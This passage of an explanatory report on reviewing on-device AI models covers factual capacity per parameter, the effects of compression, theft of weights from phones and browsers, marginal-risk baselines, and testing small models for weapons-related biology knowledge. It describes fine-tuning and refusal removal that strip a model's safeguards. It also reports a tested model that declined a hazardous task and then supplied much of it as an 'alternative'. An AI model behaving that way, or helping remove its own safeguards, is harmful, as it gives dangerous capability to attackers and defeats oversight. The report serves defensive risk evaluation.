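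The proposed remedy, Switch Distillation, uses the teacher only for the 20% of tokens where the teacher is most confident and the real text for the rest. It raised reasoning scores by 18.6 points and lowered recall by 1 point.

These results don't establish a general rule. Yuan et al. found that distillation made their student worse at hard reasoning. He et al. trained every student to match the teacher's probabilities on real text, so they did not test whether a teacher can pass on a fact that the text lacks. When a student instead trains on answers the teacher generates, it can learn any fact in them as it would from a web page.

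### How many bits a weight can hold

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured storage using biographies of invented people. Each person had a random name, birth date, birth city, university, subject and employer, which a program turned into a short English biography. Because the researchers drew the attributes from lists of known length, they could calculate that each biography contained 47.6 bits of information, not counting the name.

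They trained models with 1 million to 500 million parameters on facts about up to 10 million people. They measured the probability each model gave to the correct names and attributes, ignoring the connecting words, and calculated the minimum number of bits the model must have stored to do that well. The best models reached about 2 bits per parameter, whatever their shape, and none exceeded 2.3. After fine-tuning on questions about half of the people, the models could answer questions about the other half, which shows they could use the facts and not just recite them.

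Reaching 2 bits took about 1,000 exposures to each fact. With 100 exposures, the figure fell to about 1 bit.

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured raw memorisation by training models with 100,000 to 20 million parameters on strings of 64 random tokens. They drew each token from a vocabulary of 2,048, so a token carries 11 bits and a string carries 704 bits. Random strings have no patterns to learn, so a model can predict them better than chance only by remembering them. To calculate how much a model had memorised, they took the strings' full information content and subtracted the number of bits needed to write them out with the trained model's help. As they added strings, the amount memorised rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. One model with 6.9 million parameters levelled off at 25 million bits, the equivalent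 of about 36,000 complete strings.

The estimates probably differ because they count different things. Allen-Zhu and Li's models also had to learn English sentences in many wordings, and the 2-bit figure leaves out the space this took. Morris and colleagues' models had no language to learn, so nearly everything they stored counted. Morris and colleagues' models also trained for longer. At 2,048 strings per step, a million training steps would repeat each string in a set of 36,000 more than 50,000 times. Neither study separates these two causes. For facts that a user could ask about, 2 bits is the more relevant figure.

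Both numbers can change with the experimental setup. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports only about 0.8 bits per parameter in a similar test with random labels on small transformers, the type of network behind current language models.

Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, argue that large models may hold substantially more facts than earlier studies suggest. They searched for the smallest one-layer model that could learn a set of random facts perfectly, with careful tuning and up to 40,000 exposures per fact. For sets of 45 to 49,920 facts, the width the model needed grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts. But they count the embedding table separately, and a phone has to store that table too. The table gives every entity its own row of numbers, and it grew with the number of facts in their experiments.

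A reviewer doesn't have to settle this dispute, because a file can't hold more bits of knowledge than it has bits.

### The arithmetic for a phone

At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 3 billion parameters could store 6 billion bits, or 0.75 GB. That is enough for the attributes of about 126 million of the invented people. Allen-Zhu and Li believe that English Wikipedia and English textbooks together contain fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge, which would make 6 billion bits more than two-fifths of that total.

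The estimate is also too high for a heavily quantised model. At roughly 2 bits per weight, the entire file of Apple's 2025 on-device model is only about 0.75 GB. To hold 6 billion bits of facts, it would have to use practically every bit for facts, leaving none for grammar or reasoning.

Allen-Zhu and Li tested quantisation by rounding the weights of finished models. Rounding from 16 bits to 8 made almost no difference. Rounding to 4 bits cut capacity to 0.7 bits per parameter, though they suggest that simulating the rounding during training, as Apple does, could help. Morris and colleagues tested only higher precisions. Going from 32 bits to 16 reduced their average from 3.83 to 3.51 bits per parameter, so most of the extra 16 bits stored nothing. A model with 2-bit weights can't reach their figure of 3.6 bits per parameter, because each weight can hold at most 2 bits.

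| Assumption | Bits per parameter | 3 billion parameters | 20 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random strings, 16-bit weights | 3.6 | 10.8 billion bits (1.35 GB) | 72 billion bits (9 GB) |
| Facts seen 1,000 times, 8- or 16-bit weights | 2 | 6 billion bits (0.75 GB) | 40 billion bits (5 GB) |
| Facts seen 100 times, 16-bit weights | 1 | 3 billion bits (0.38 GB) | 20 billion bits (2.5 GB) |
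| Facts after rounding to 4 bits | 0.7 | 2.1 billion bits (0.26 GB) | 14 billion bits (1.75 GB) |
| Absolute limit if every weight has 2 bits | 2 | 6 billion bits (0.75 GB) | 40 billion bits (5 GB) |

None of these studies tested 2-bit weights. In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, facts took up about a quarter of the bits in an 8-bit model and a little under a fifth in a 4-bit one. If similar fractions held at 2 bits, the 3-billion-parameter model would store 1 to 1.5 billion bits of facts. That is a guess, but a more sensible starting point than 6 billion.

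### Why a sparse model's total size is the limit

The last column assumes that all 20 billion parameters store facts. That may seem wrong for a model like Apple's, which leaves most of them in flash storage during any one request. At 2 bits each, the 1 to 4 billion active parameters alone would hold 2 to 8 billion bits.

In the usual sparse design, some layers consist of many parallel blocks, called experts, and a small router chooses one or a few of them for each token. A question about medieval history may go through different experts from a question about enzymes, so each expert can store facts that the others lack. The number of active parameters limits the computation per token, but the model can draw on all of its experts over thousands of different questions.

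Allen-Zhu and Li tested this with models that had 32 experts per layer and used 8.8% of their parameters at a time. These models stored only 1.3 times less knowledge than ordinary models of the same total size. They would have stored about 11 times less if capacity depended only on active parameters. With the measured reduction, a 20-billion-parameter sparse model has room for about 31 billion bits at 8-bit precision, and proportionally less at lower precision.

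Real models show the same tendency. Across 41 sparse open-weight models, Li found that total parameters explained 67% of the variation in factual scores, while active parameters explained 41%.

### What compression does to knowledge scores

Capacity limits how much knowledge a model can hold. How much a finished model loses when a developer shrinks it is a separate question. *UNICOMP* (von Rad, Cao and Geiger, 2026) compares seven compression techniques and reports how much of the original model's score each compressed version keeps. The table gives some of its results for LLaMA-3.1-8B, an open-weight model from Meta. The MMLU retention ratios are calculated from the scores, with 25% as the score for guessing.

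| Version | MMLU score | MMLU retention ratio | Average share of knowledge scores kept | Average share of reasoning scores kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.4 | – | – | – |
| Quantised to 4 bits (GPTQ) | 61.4 | 100% | 99.9% | 81.2% |
| Pruned, half of the weights removed (Wanda) | 40.6 | 43% | 83.7% | 40.2% |
| Pruned to half size, then distilled (Minitron-Width) | 58.0 | 91% | 95.1% | 61.4% |

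Von Rad and colleagues conclude that compression largely preserves factual knowledge and damages reasoning more. The figures support this for quantisation and distillation, but the 83.7% for pruning is misleading because it averages raw scores without correcting for guessing. On MMLU, the pruned model lost more than half of its advantage over guessing. The damage also depends on the model. The same pruning method left Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B with a retention ratio of 90% on that exam.

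The distillation result doesn't necessarily contradict He and colleagues, whose students gained more in reasoning than in recall, because the two studies made different comparisons. He and colleagues trained the same small model with and without a teacher. Von Rad and colleagues compared the distilled model in the table with the larger model it was cut down from. Their knowledge tests were also all multiple choice, the format on which He and colleagues' students improved too.

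Quantisation to 4 bits is similarly puzzling. It is nearly harmless here but cut capacity by more than half in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, even though both teams used versions of the same method. This is probably because Allen-Zhu and Li had filled their models with facts almost to the limit, so any loss of precision destroyed some of them. MMLU covers facts that textbooks and websites repeat constantly, and a model may store those robustly enough to survive rounding. A good MMLU score after quantisation is therefore weak evidence about whether obscure facts survived.

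### A rare fact may still be in the file

Safety reviewers often care about obscure facts, and capacity estimates are of little help with these because a single fact takes up so little space. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that Wikipedia and the textbooks hold fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge in about 20 billion words. At that rate, a 1,000-word document would contain fewer than 700 bits on average. Even the low guess of 1 billion bits for the model's capacity leaves room for more than a million such documents.

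Which facts a model keeps depends largely on how often they appeared in training and what surrounded them. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed seven parts of useless text with one part of useful text, the models stored up to 20 times less of the useful part at 100 exposures. Marking the useful text with a special token reduced the loss to a factor of 2. A subject that is rare on the web can therefore be well represented in a model if the developer repeated it, labelled it or included it in a fine-tuning set. Even in the group of facts where He and colleagues' teacher was least certain, their 1-billion-parameter student got the start of the answer right 5% of the time, and nobody could have predicted from the student's size which answers those would be.

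A wrong answer doesn't prove that the fact is absent either. Allen-Zhu and Li describe models trained on biographies that each appeared in only one wording. The models could complete the original sentences but almost never correctly answered questions about the same people, even after fine-tuning on questions and answers about other people. Refusals also hide knowledge, and Li estimates that they can lower a heavily safety-tuned model's factual score by tens of percentage points.

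Capacity limits only the facts that a model can't derive. A model that knows general chemistry and can reason, for example, may work out a specific result that appears nowhere in its training text. Li therefore excluded questions that a model could answer by applying a rule.

### Search tools supply missing facts

A document search tool lets a model answer from text it never memorised. The model writes a query, and ordinary software searches a collection of documents for matching passages and adds them to the prompt. The model then uses the passages to write an answer. Updating the collection changes what the model can answer without changing its weights.

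Li cites a 2023 study by Mallen and colleagues, who found that language models are unreliable on less popular facts and that looking up documents works when the models can't recall a fact. Storing those documents is hardly an obstacle. English Wikipedia had 4.5 billion words in early 2024, which at six characters a word is about 27 GB before compression. That is a lot for a phone app, but someone who has copied a model's weights can run it with whatever documents they like on a laptop, where 27 GB is very little.

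Access to a search tool weakens any safety argument that relies on a small model's ignorance. The student still has to write a sensible query, recognise the right passage and apply it correctly, so skill becomes the limit, and skill improves from year to year in models of the same size. For now this limit can still matter, as E2B's low scores on tool use and very long prompts suggest. A reviewer should test the student both with and without a search tool, because testing only without one may badly understate what an attacker could do with the student.

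### How to use a capacity estimate

Capacity estimates are useful for checking claims about how broad a model's knowledge is. Li estimates the effective size of Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged only by how many facts it knows, at 0.9 to 9.6 trillion parameters. At the same number of bits per parameter, a 3-billion-parameter student could store at most about 0.3% of what such a model could, so it can't contain a copy of everything the larger model knows.

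Even so, a model with 0.3% of the storage can answer far more than 0.3% of the questions, because a small model mostly keeps the facts that come up often. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 79.5% on Li's test, which corresponds to a central estimate of 3 trillion parameters. By the same calibration, a typical model a thousand times smaller would score about 32%, or 40% of the larger model's score.

The reviewer should start from the size of the file that will ship, count all of its parameters, and treat the result as an upper limit on how much factual knowledge the model can hold. This limit can't show whether the model lacks a particular fact, such as a step in a hazardous biological procedure. To check that, the reviewer has to test for the fact using several wordings and a setup in which the model doesn't refuse to answer. Failing every test makes it more likely that the model lacks the fact but doesn't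 prove it.

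## Working out what an attacker gains by copying the weights

Someone has already copied and published Gemini Nano, an on-device model that Google ships in Android phones and in its Chrome browser. Android Authority's *Google weighs in on Chrome's weights.bin controversy* (2026) explains that Chrome on desktop computers keeps the model on the user's disk as a file of several gigabytes. A copy from a 2024 test build of the browser appeared on Hugging Face, a site where people share models, under the title *GEMINI NANO EXTRACTED FROM CHROME CANARY VERSION 128.0.6557.0*.

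Google can replace the model inside Chrome but not copies stored elsewhere. Google's *Understand built-in model management in Chrome* (2025) describes how the browser picks a variant to suit the computer, such as one with 4 or 2 billion parameters, and downloads adapters for the features that need them. Chrome also downloads a complete new model with every update. If an update fixes a safety problem, an attacker who copied the earlier model can keep using it.

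Models inside phone apps have been poorly protected for years. *Mind Your Weight(s)* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2020), a large-scale study of mobile apps, found that their models were insufficiently protected. In 2024, *DEMISTIFY* found that developers had added protective measures but that outsiders could still extract and reuse the models. According to *TZ-LLM* (2025), most apps leave their models completely unprotected, and others encrypt only the file, which leaves readable weights exposed in memory. *SoK* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reviewed research on attacks and defences and concluded that existing defences remain partial. It also points out that many published attacks on on-device AI, which include tampering as well as theft, rely on strong assumptions about how developers deploy the model.

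Gemini Nano, Android's own language model, has stronger protection. It runs inside AICore, a system service that Google describes as isolated from most other software on the phone. Only a full operating system update can change the short list of exceptions. AICore also has no direct internet access. An ordinary app sends AICore a prompt and gets an answer back without handling the model file.

That isolation depends on the operating system working as intended. *FlexServe* (2026) points out that the kernel, the core of a mobile operating system, is large and prone to bugs, and that an attacker who compromises it can steal the weights while the model runs. The attacker may also be the phone's owner, who can bypass the manufacturer's restrictions. For this reason, *TZ-LLM* proposes running the model inside TrustZone, a hardware-protected area of Arm processors.

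A reviewer should still assume that someone will extract a phone model, because one success is enough. If 1,000 capable people try and each has an independent 0.5% chance, the probability that at least one succeeds is $1 - 0.995^{1000}$, or about 99%. Real attempts aren't independent, since phones share a design that may stop everyone or have a single flaw that lets everyone in. But a company can't know in advance whether its design has such a flaw, and Gemini Nano is available on over 140 million devices, according to Google's Android Developers Blog. Good protection may delay extraction, which is useful because public models improve in the meantime.

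### What possession adds to ordinary use

Anyone with the device can already run the model, often offline. AICore keeps no record of prompts or answers after processing them, so Google would have no log of misuse even if the attacker didn't copy the weights. Copying them therefore changes less than it would for a server model, but it does remove the remaining limits.

| | Ordinary use on the device | With a copy of the weights |
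|---|---|---|
| Number of queries | As many as the feature and the device allow | As many as the attacker's hardware can run |
| What the user sees | Usually finished text | The text and the logit of every possible token |
| Changes to the model | The developer's updates and adapters | Any fine-tuning the attacker chooses |
| Input and output filters | Whatever the product applies | None |
| Withdrawal | The developer can replace or delete the model | The copy keeps working |

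Unlimited queries help most when the attacker can recognise a correct answer. If a model succeeds at a task in 5% of independent attempts, 50 attempts give a 92% chance of at least one success. This is useful for writing a program, which the attacker can run to see whether it works. It is much less useful for laboratory advice, because testing each answer could take weeks and, on average, 47 or 48 of the 50 would be wrong.

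Access to logits saves an attacker many queries. In the coffee example, the teacher's probability for "shoe" was about 0.0022. Someone who saw only sampled words would need roughly 46,000 samples to estimate that probability with a standard error of 10% of its value, but someone with the weights can read it after a single calculation. This saving helps mainly with copying a model's behaviour or checking what was in its training data, and less with getting a dangerous answer.

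The most serious ability an attacker gains by copying the weights is fine-tuning. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) notes that fine-tuning can bypass the safeguards built into a model whose weights are public, and the same is true of a stolen model. Filters that run outside the model aren't included in the copied file. AICore, for example, has built-in safety filters, so a test through AICore measures the model and the filters together. A reviewer who wants to know what an attacker would get has to test the model without the filters.

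### The marginal-gain test

An attacker who could have downloaded an equally useful model gains no new skill by stealing one. For a given task, the marginal gain is

$$M = p_{\text{public + student}} - p_{\text{public}}$$

where $p_{\text{public}}$ is the attacker's chance of success with public models and tools, and $p_{\text{public + student}}$ is the chance with the extracted student as well.

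The first step is to compare the student with the best open-weight model of similar size. Both take the same tests of general ability and hazardous skill, with equal tools, attempts and fine-tuning. If only one still refuses questions, its score will understate what it can do.

General tests are included because they help explain a high score on hazardous knowledge. A student that is 8 points ahead on both kinds of test is probably just a better model. If it is 8 points ahead on hazardous knowledge but level on general science, something in its training data or its teacher's answers probably taught it that subject in particular, and the developer may be able to find and remove the source.

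"Similar size" is ambiguous for a sparse model. Apple's 20-billion-parameter model uses 1 to 4 billion parameters per request, so it could be compared with a public model of 4 billion parameters or one of 20 billion. The smaller one is a fairer match for computation and the larger one for stored facts, so it makes sense to test against both.

The comparison should also include the strongest open-weight model that runs on one consumer graphics card, because an attacker with a good PC isn't limited to models of the student's size. A student that beats only the small public models still helps an attacker who needs a small model, for instance to run on a phone or to run many copies cheaply.

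Copying the student can help an attacker even if its average score is lower than the best public model's. Suppose that out of 100 tasks the public model completes 45 and the student completes 40, with 30 in common. An attacker who has both models and can recognise success completes 55, so $M$ is 10 percentage points. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, consider it unlikely that combining two risky models would add nothing. A reviewer should therefore check which tasks only the student completed.

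A small test can also miss a real gain. If two models each score around 50% on 198 questions, the number in GPQA Diamond, the difference between their scores has a 95% margin of about plus or minus 10 points, treating the results as independent. Reducing the margin to 5 points would take about 770 questions. Comparing the models question by question usually narrows the margin, but finding "no significant difference" on a short test doesn't show that there is no gain. The reviewer should decide beforehand how large a gain would matter and use a test long enough to detect it.

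$M$ is a difference rather than a ratio because the same percentage increase can mean very different amounts of harm. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) makes this point by comparing heart attacks with shark attacks. Heart attacks kill far more people, so the same percentage rise would cause far more additional deaths. A student that raises an attacker's success rate from 0.1% to 0.2% doubles it but adds only one success per thousand attempts. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm one success would do.

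### A student with a public base and one without

Google used Gemma 4 as the base model for Gemini Nano 4, the next generation of its Android model. According to 9to5Google's *Google previews Gemini Nano 4 for Android AICore, coming this year*, Nano 4 Fast is based on Gemma 4 E2B and Nano 4 Full on Gemma 4 E4B. Anyone can download and modify both Gemma models under an Apache licence. Google announced the connection in April 2026 and planned to launch Nano 4 on flagship phones later that year.

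Someone who extracts Nano 4 therefore gets a version of Gemma 4, which was already free. Publishing Gemma 4 exposed whatever the two models have in common, so the attacker can gain only what Google changed afterwards, such as fine-tuning, optimisation for phones and adapters. Google can check how much these changes add by running Nano 4 Full and E4B on the same tests. This reasoning may not apply to earlier versions of Gemini Nano, including the one in the 2024 copy, and it doesn't mean that Gemma 4 itself is harmless.

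Apple's 2026 models are proprietary, so a reviewer can't point to a public base model instead of testing them. Gemma 4 is a natural comparison because it also has a link to Gemini. If Apple's 3-billion-parameter model did no better than Gemma 4 E2B on a hazardous subject, and completed no tasks that public models failed, an attacker would gain nothing in that subject by copying it.

The invented scores below show how the two cases can differ. They are percentages correct after fine-tuning has removed refusals.

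| Model | General science | Hazardous knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Student with a public base | 58 | 50 |
| Its public base | 58 | 49 |
| Proprietary student | 55 | 58 |
| Best public model of similar size | 54 | 49 |
| Best public model for one graphics card | 80 | 63 |

Copying the student with a public base gives an attacker no clear advantage, because a 1-point difference is well within the error of most tests. The proprietary student leads its public counterpart by 1 point on general science but by 9 points on hazardous knowledge, and that larger lead should prompt a search through its training data. An attacker with a gaming PC would still do better on average with the larger public model. The remaining concern is that such an attacker could use the proprietary student for the questions that only it answered correctly.

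### How far public models trail the frontier

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reported in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The average gap on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score, was 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025 Epoch AI had put the gap at three months and 7 points, so it had grown slightly, if at all.

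Individual comparisons are less certain than the averages. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 151.6, and GPT-5.5, released three days later, scored 158.2. Their uncertainty ranges overlap (148.4 to 159.3 and 155.4 to 165.8).

The best open-weight models generally need server hardware. Open models that run on home computers trail the frontier by a year or less, according to the latest estimate listed on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page, from August 2025. The underlying analysis, preserved by Longterm Wiki, covered models with up to 40 billion parameters running on a single top gaming graphics card, then under $2,500. It found that they matched the frontier of 6 to 12 months earlier. Epoch cautioned that developers are more likely to optimise small open models for particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer.

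Gemma 4's 31B model is within that size limit and scores almost twice as high as the phone-sized E2B on GPQA Diamond. So for general ability, an extracted phone model is unlikely to help anyone who owns a good gaming PC. The lag also gives a rough idea of how much protection is worth. If Epoch's consumer estimate still holds, a barrier that delays extraction by a year would last until home computers can run models as capable as today's frontier models, which are far ahead of any phone model.

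Hazardous skills may not follow the general trend. Epoch estimates the lag on cyber tasks at 6 to 7 months, and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates it at 4 to 7. In other hazardous subjects, the public alternatives might stay weak for much longer if their developers filter the training data. A proprietary student trained on unfiltered text could then outperform them in the subject where it does the most harm, even though it is mediocre at everything else.

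### Can each release excuse the next?

Critics of judging models by marginal risk object that this allows danger to grow without limit. Each new model passes because it adds only a little to what is already available, and it then becomes part of the baseline for the next. Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of success without AI, and a rule allows each release to add up to 3 percentage points to what the previous ones made possible. Six releases could each add the full 3 points and comply with the rule, but together they would raise the chance to 28%.

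*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls it "a slippery slope, and bad risk management policy" when developers judge successive open-weight releases by the risk each adds to what is already available. Yet it also recommends comparing a new model with other available models, as well as the web, to assess what that one release adds. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) similarly warns that shifting baselines could let total risk rise undetected.

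OpenAI's release of its open-weight gpt-oss models illustrates the reasoning that worries critics. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* reports that the company released them after concluding that they were not substantially more dangerous than existing models. The article calls this standard "a moving target" and adds that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks without presenting comparable evaluations. If models are judged only by how much danger they add to what is already available, a developer that does no testing can raise the baseline for everyone else.

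Companies that assess marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds to what is already available, argue that withholding a model prevents little harm if an equivalent is a free download. *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, adds that a fixed baseline could hold back careful developers while others proceed with weaker safeguards. It acknowledges that a moving baseline can produce "risk creep". Williams and colleagues found that by October 2025 at least six companies' safety policies referred to competitors' models in this way. Under OpenAI's policy, the company would have to confirm the competitor's model rigorously, announce any reduction in its own safeguards, and stay more protective than the competitor.

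Williams and colleagues doubt that such reductions leave the total risk unchanged, because attackers may not know that another company's model is more dangerous, or may find it hard to switch. These reasons are weaker for theft of weights from a phone, since anyone capable of that almost certainly knows about open-weight models, and downloading a model is easier than extracting one. But their point about combining models applies in full, and once someone posts a stolen model, it is as easy to download as any other.

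The companies argue convincingly that one extraction would add little, but this doesn't show that the total risk is acceptable. The argument is weakest when a company compares a model with its own earlier releases. Google can truthfully say that Gemini Nano 4 adds little to Gemma 4, but someone still had to judge Gemma 4 against something other than Google's previous model.

### When to freeze the baseline

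To work out what extraction would add, the reviewer should compare the student with models that anyone can download on the day of the decision, including Gemma 4, because an attacker will use whatever is available. Models that are only announced or available only through a monitored service should be left out. The reviewer should choose the comparison models and tests before seeing the student's scores, then check for new public models just before shipping. Each major update to the student needs a fresh comparison because the old result applies to a different file.

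A developer judging whether a skill is acceptable at all should keep the baseline fixed. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* suggests technology from 2023 as one possible baseline and recommends that developers state which kind they use. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses an earlier baseline, the risk without any language models. It estimates that risk from historical rates, past incidents and expert review, then calculates how much language models add. In the invented series of releases, a limit fixed at 10 percentage points above the original 10% would have stopped the fourth release, which raised the attacker's chance to 22%.

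A frozen baseline matters most for rare, irreversible harms such as those from biological weapons. It is also the right choice for accidents, which become more common as the number of users grows. If a model gives dangerous health advice, installing it on millions of phones will hurt more people even if an equally bad model is already available for download.

The two baselines can give different results. A student may add nothing to what is public and still exceed the frozen limit, because public models have exceeded it too. Keeping that student off phones would not take the skill away from attackers, but a phone feature that summarises messages or suggests replies does not need weapons knowledge. The developer can usually remove the skill rather than argue that someone else released it first.

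## Testing a small model for biological and chemical weapons knowledge

A developer has to measure how much weapons knowledge a student model has before deciding whether to remove that knowledge. This requires running the same tests under several conditions, because the score depends on whether the model refuses to answer, what further training an attacker gives it and which documents it can search.

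### Four conditions and three models

| Condition | What the reviewer tests | What the score shows |
|---|---|---|
| As shipped | The quantised file with its adapters and the product's filters | What an ordinary user could get |
| Refusals out of the way | A version that tries to answer every question | What the weights contain |
| After fine-tuning on the subject | The same model after further training on relevant scientific text | What a capable attacker could turn it into |
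| With document search | Each of the versions above, with a collection of papers to consult | What the model can do with facts it never stored |

In each condition, testers should run the same tests on a public model of similar size and on a frontier model, ideally the actual teacher. The public model's score shows how much capability an attacker could have had without the shipped model. The frontier model's score is the denominator of the retention ratio. Only the frontier model's owner can fine-tune it or switch off its safeguards, so an outside reviewer may have to use published scores for that comparison.

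A low score from the shipped model is hard to interpret because a refusal usually counts as a wrong answer. The developer can avoid this problem by testing a version saved before safety training. How much difference this makes depends on the test. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) reports that removing the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3 models hardly changed their scores on multiple-choice biology questions. But the original models typically complied with fewer than 5% of openly dangerous requests, and the altered ones with up to 95%.

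Some models also refuse exam questions. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that tests AI models, found that Claude Opus 4 refused over 90% of its Human Pathogen Capabilities Test and GPT-5.4 refused 35%. SecureBio also reports scores that leave out refused questions, but these can mislead if the model mainly refuses hard questions. Counting refusals can also miss content that a model provides despite refusing. When SecureBio tested a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 in April 2026, the model sometimes declined a task and then offered an "alternative" that contained much of the requested content.

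Fine-tuning can bring out knowledge the model already has, but it can also teach the model facts from the attacker's documents. Giving the public model the same fine-tuning helps separate these effects, since both models then receive the same new facts. Practice with exam questions can also raise scores. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained a model on ordinary multiple-choice questions, after filtering out any that might teach it biology research. Its score on a set of hazardous-knowledge questions still rose by 2 points, so a gain of that size is weak evidence of hazardous knowledge.

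Developers sometimes skip the fine-tuning test. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), which assesses an open-weight programming model with 32 billion parameters, omits it on the assumption that a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models. That assumption does not suit a stolen phone model, because someone who can extract the weights can probably also fine-tune them, and anyone can use the result once it is online.

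To test document search, O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and asked models each question with and without the relevant abstract. Even models whose training data had been filtered did well when they could read the abstract. This is easier than real document search because the model doesn't have to find the right passage. Meta gave its models a search tool for a different set of questions about published papers, and they scored much higher with it. The tool's collection included every paper the questions came from, so an attacker with a less complete collection might do worse.

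O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person could use the same search tool without a language model, which would limit what the model adds. This argument is more convincing for a trained biologist than for a novice who can't follow the papers. The reviewer should therefore compare a person who has the student model and a search tool with a person who has only the search tool.

### What a WMDP score means

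The most widely used test of hazardous knowledge is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a public set of multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The biology part has 1,273 questions and the chemistry part has 408. Each question has four options, so guessing earns about 25%. Experts wrote the questions to cover knowledge that is related to weapons but not itself dangerous to publish. A high score therefore shows that a model has absorbed a lot of material close to the hazardous subject, but not that it can plan an attack or that it knows the specific facts the writers deliberately left out.

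It may not even show that much, because many of the biology answers can be guessed from the options alone. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest option scores 46%, and that three large models scored between 50% and 55% when given the options without the questions. The highest score came from Llama 3.3 70B, whose training data ended before the test was released, so it can't have memorised the answers.

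All three models chose the correct answer to 405 questions without seeing the questions themselves. Independent guessing would have made all three right on only about 20. O'Brien and colleagues removed those 405 questions, leaving 868 "robust" ones. For another version, they dropped the questions that make no sense without the options and had the model calculate how likely each answer was without showing it the others. Guessing would still score 25% on this version.

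Both versions are harder than the original, but lost shortcuts don't explain all of the drop in score. In some questions, the right option is a true statement about biology and the others are false, so a model could pick it by knowing the subject. Removing these questions removes some evidence of real knowledge. The version without options can understate knowledge, because a model may know a fact and still give a low probability to the exact wording of the answer. The extent of a model's knowledge probably lies between its scores on the original and on the version without options.

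### Biology scores by model size

The table gives the percentage of WMDP biology questions that each model answered correctly. The Llama 3 scores are approximate. The Qwen3 and Mistral Small scores come from *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025). The models with three scores are the instruction-tuned versions that O'Brien and colleagues tested.

| Model | Parameters | All questions | Robust questions | Options hidden |
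|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 1B | 1 billion | 55 | – | – |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4 billion | 63.9 | 53.7 | 38.1 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 7 billion | 66.4 | 56.5 | 45.4 |
| Tulu 3 8B | 8 billion | 69.6 | 61.4 | 49.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion | 72.4 | 64.6 | 46.3 |
| Qwen3 8B | 8 billion | 78.6 | – | – |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 24 billion | 79.4 | – | – |
| Code World Model | 32 billion | 78.1 | – | – |
| gpt-oss-120b | 120 billion | 86.3 | – | – |
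| Llama 3 405B | 405 billion | 85 | – | – |
| Qwen3-Coder | 480 billion | 83.2 | – | – |

Meta compared its Code World Model with three larger open-weight models on this test, and the four scored between 78.1% and 86.4%, with Llama 4 Maverick the highest. Qwen3 8B also scored within that range, with a quarter of the parameters of Meta's model. Even Gemma 3 4B scored above the human expert baseline of 60.5% that *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* gives. A model with 4 billion parameters is not a better biologist than an expert, so its higher score reflects the limits of the test more than the model's ability.

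Within the Llama 3 family, the score rises by roughly 11 or 12 points for each tenfold increase in size. The 1-billion-parameter model scores 55%, a retention ratio of about 50% against the 405-billion-parameter model. However, Llama 3.3 70B also scored about 55% without reading the questions, so it is unclear whether the smallest models have much knowledge of the subject until someone tests them on the robust questions.

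Hiding the options makes a large difference to Gemma 3 4B's score. If a model knows some answers and guesses the rest, a score of 63.9% corresponds to knowing about 52% of the answers, and a score of 38.1% to knowing about 17%. Tulu 3 and Llama 3.1, both with 8 billion parameters, swap ranks when the options are hidden, which is a good reason not to rank models by a 3-point gap on the full test.

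None of these studies tested a model that Apple, Google, Microsoft or Samsung ships on its devices. Gemma 3 4B is the closest, since Google developed it and it is about the same size as one of the Gemini Nano variants that Chrome installs. But Gemini Nano's score can't be inferred from Gemma's, because training can affect scores as much as size does. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B are the same size, but their scores differ by 6 or 7 points. Llama 3.1 8B also refused 74% of the questions in a biology safety test, while Qwen3 8B refused 19%.

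The table has no small models from 2026. Li found that factual scores barely improve over time at a fixed model size, which suggests that newer small models may not do much better on stored facts. The finding is less reassuring about reasoning, which has improved quickly in small models.

There is less evidence on chemistry. Meta's four models scored between 64.6% and 76.5% on WMDP's chemistry questions, and even the smallest is much too big for a phone. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* reports that scores on the other parts of WMDP rise with model size much as its biology scores do. A phone-sized model would probably do worse than Meta's models on chemistry, but a reviewer would need to test it to find out by how much.

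### What the Virology Capabilities Test adds

SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety developed the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) to measure whether a model can help troubleshoot laboratory work. Its 322 questions, many of which depend on images, cover practical skills that virologists usually learn in the lab, in methods with both legitimate and harmful uses. SecureBio left out overtly hazardous material and general molecular biology. Meta lists the test as private, so it is less likely than WMDP to have entered the training data of a model or its teacher.

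Guessing rarely works on this test. In the version described in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), each question lists 4 to 10 statements, and a correct answer must identify exactly which are true. Flipping a coin for each statement would succeed about 6% of the time with 4 statements and 0.1% with 10. Human experts, who had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could consult anything except language models and colleagues, scored 22.2%.

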